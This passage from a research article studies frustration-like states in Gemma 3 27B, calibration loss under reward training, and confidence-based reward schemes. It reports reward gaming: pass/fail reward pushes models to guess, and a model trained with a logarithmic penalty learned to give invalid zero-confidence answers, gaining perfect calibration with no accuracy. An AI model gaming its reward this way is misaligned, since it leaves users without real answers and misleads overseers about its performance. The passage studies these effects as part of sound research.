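- The state should predict behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it.
- A model trained to have a different state should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

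Testing the model on identical conversations before and after training would improve any before-and-after study. A model's earlier answers become part of its input, so training it to write calmly also makes its later input calmer. That alone might change its activations.

Jhaveri and colleagues applied the tests to Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. After four rejections of its responses to ordinary requests, another model rated Gemma's frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection. Readings from a replicated version of the welfare axis also moved toward failure. But different measures peaked in different settings, and the researchers concluded that they had found a family of related states rather than a single one. Rejection can't separate value from expected success, because it is a reason to lower estimates of both.

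The researchers also warn that training a model to react less to failure could make it worse at noticing failure. To check, they gave Gemma maths solutions with a corrupted step and measured how often it repaired the error. The table compares four kinds of training with the original model. Some versions learned from Gemma's own correct solutions, narrated in a calm or neutral tone, and some also practised finding and fixing planted errors.

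| Training | Change in the effect of rejection on frustration (points out of 10) | Change in repair rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error practice | −1.78 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration with error practice | −1.20 | About the same |
| Calm narration without error practice | −1.18 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful character | −2.11 | −5.2 |

Training Gemma on calm narration with error practice made it less frustrated and slightly better at repairing mistakes, so frustration can fall without error repair getting worse. This is only half of a double dissociation between reacting to failure and detecting it, because no training in the table reduced error repair while leaving frustration unchanged. Repair depends on skill as well as confidence, so a model might suspect an error without being able to fix it.

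### How reward training changes calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfect score is zero. Unlike AUROC, this measure is sensitive to overconfidence.

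Early studies found good calibration in models trained on text. Jhaveri and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which larger models were broadly calibrated about which questions they could answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured the calibration error of the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions. The error rose from 0.007 after text prediction to 0.074 after the later training that turned the model into an assistant. That later training included reward from human feedback.

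A simple example explains why reward training might have this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence favours one of them with a probability of 0.7. A model that predicts text does best by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. Under pass/fail reward, a model that picks the favoured answer with probability q has an expected reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

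Expected reward is highest when q, the probability of giving the favoured answer, is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give that answer every time, even though it will still be right only 70% of the time. This changes the answer probability from a forecast into a policy for choosing answers.

Poorer calibration after reward training is therefore weak evidence that confidence has merged with value, or that the model has lost its estimate of success. The estimate could survive elsewhere in the activations. Pass/fail reward also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while admitting ignorance gets no reward. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that attributes false answers partly to this incentive and proposes rewarding models for abstaining when unsure.

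Models trained as assistants retain useful information about confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that Gemma 3 27B's answer probabilities still predict fairly well which of its answers are correct. A model's probabilities can rank its answers well and still be too high, so this result is compatible with the overconfidence that OpenAI found in GPT-4.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tracked confidence through training more directly. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to state its confidence and compared this with how uncertain it was among the possible answers when it answered directly. The two already matched better than chance after text prediction alone. The match improved after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and again after further fine-tuning.

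In a second task, the model chose whether to answer a question or delegate it. Fine-tuning on this task also improved its stated confidence, although the training labels only indicated whether to answer or delegate. The activations from which the model reported its confidence came to contain more information about its uncertainty, and their directions for confidence aligned with directions for certainty about the answer. Changing the activations along relevant directions affected the reports but had little effect on accuracy, whereas silencing the "value neurons" in Qwen nearly destroyed its ability to do maths.

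The study concludes that training routes existing uncertainty signals into reports and decisions, as Han and colleagues conclude that maze training recruits an existing axis. This routing may lead to the assessment that Gemma stores just after its answer and uses for its confidence ratings. The study doesn't show that the reports became better calibrated, because it compared them with the model's own uncertainty rather than its accuracy. If reward training had made the answer probabilities overconfident, reports that matched them more closely would be overconfident too. The extra fine-tuning also reveals little about value, because no task varied what a correct answer was worth.

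### Rewarding calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds confidence to the reward itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and its reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. With a confidence of 0.6, the model earns 0.84 or loses 0.36. The paper reports that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary pass/fail training made calibration worse.

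If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so a perfectly calibrated model has an expected reward of p². Stating any other confidence lowers it.

| Success probability | Value under pass/fail reward | Value under the calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
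| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

This training directly encourages the model to make its expected success available for reporting, but it doesn't separate that estimate from value. Value still rises whenever p rises, so each can be calculated from the other. The relation is no longer linear, but a linear probe would have trouble distinguishing the two, because the correlation between p and p² is 0.97 if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

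The choice of penalty matters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tested a logarithmic penalty, under which the expected reward of a calibrated model is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Under the logarithmic penalty, using natural logarithms, an honest attempt with a 34% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.30. A deliberately invalid answer given with zero confidence has a reward of 0. On a toy prediction task, a model trained with this penalty learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. A model trained with the squared penalty reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02, because an attempt with a 34% chance of success had an expected reward of 0.12 under that penalty.

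The logarithmic penalty does make value distinguishable from expected success. As the probability of success p rises from 0, value falls until p reaches 0.27, then rises, returning to 0 at about 0.65. A certain failure and a 65% chance of success therefore have the same value for a calibrated model. A probe for value should give the same output in both cases, unlike a probe for expected success.

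Researchers could create similar cases with the squared penalty by inserting a stated confidence themselves. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of being right and the inserted confidence is 0.23, the expected reward is 0.36, the same as for an answer with a 0.6 chance and a stated confidence of 0.6. The inserted number changes the expected reward but not whether the answer is correct. When the model processes that number, a value signal should fall and a signal for expected success should stay the same, provided the model doesn't treat the number as evidence about its answer.
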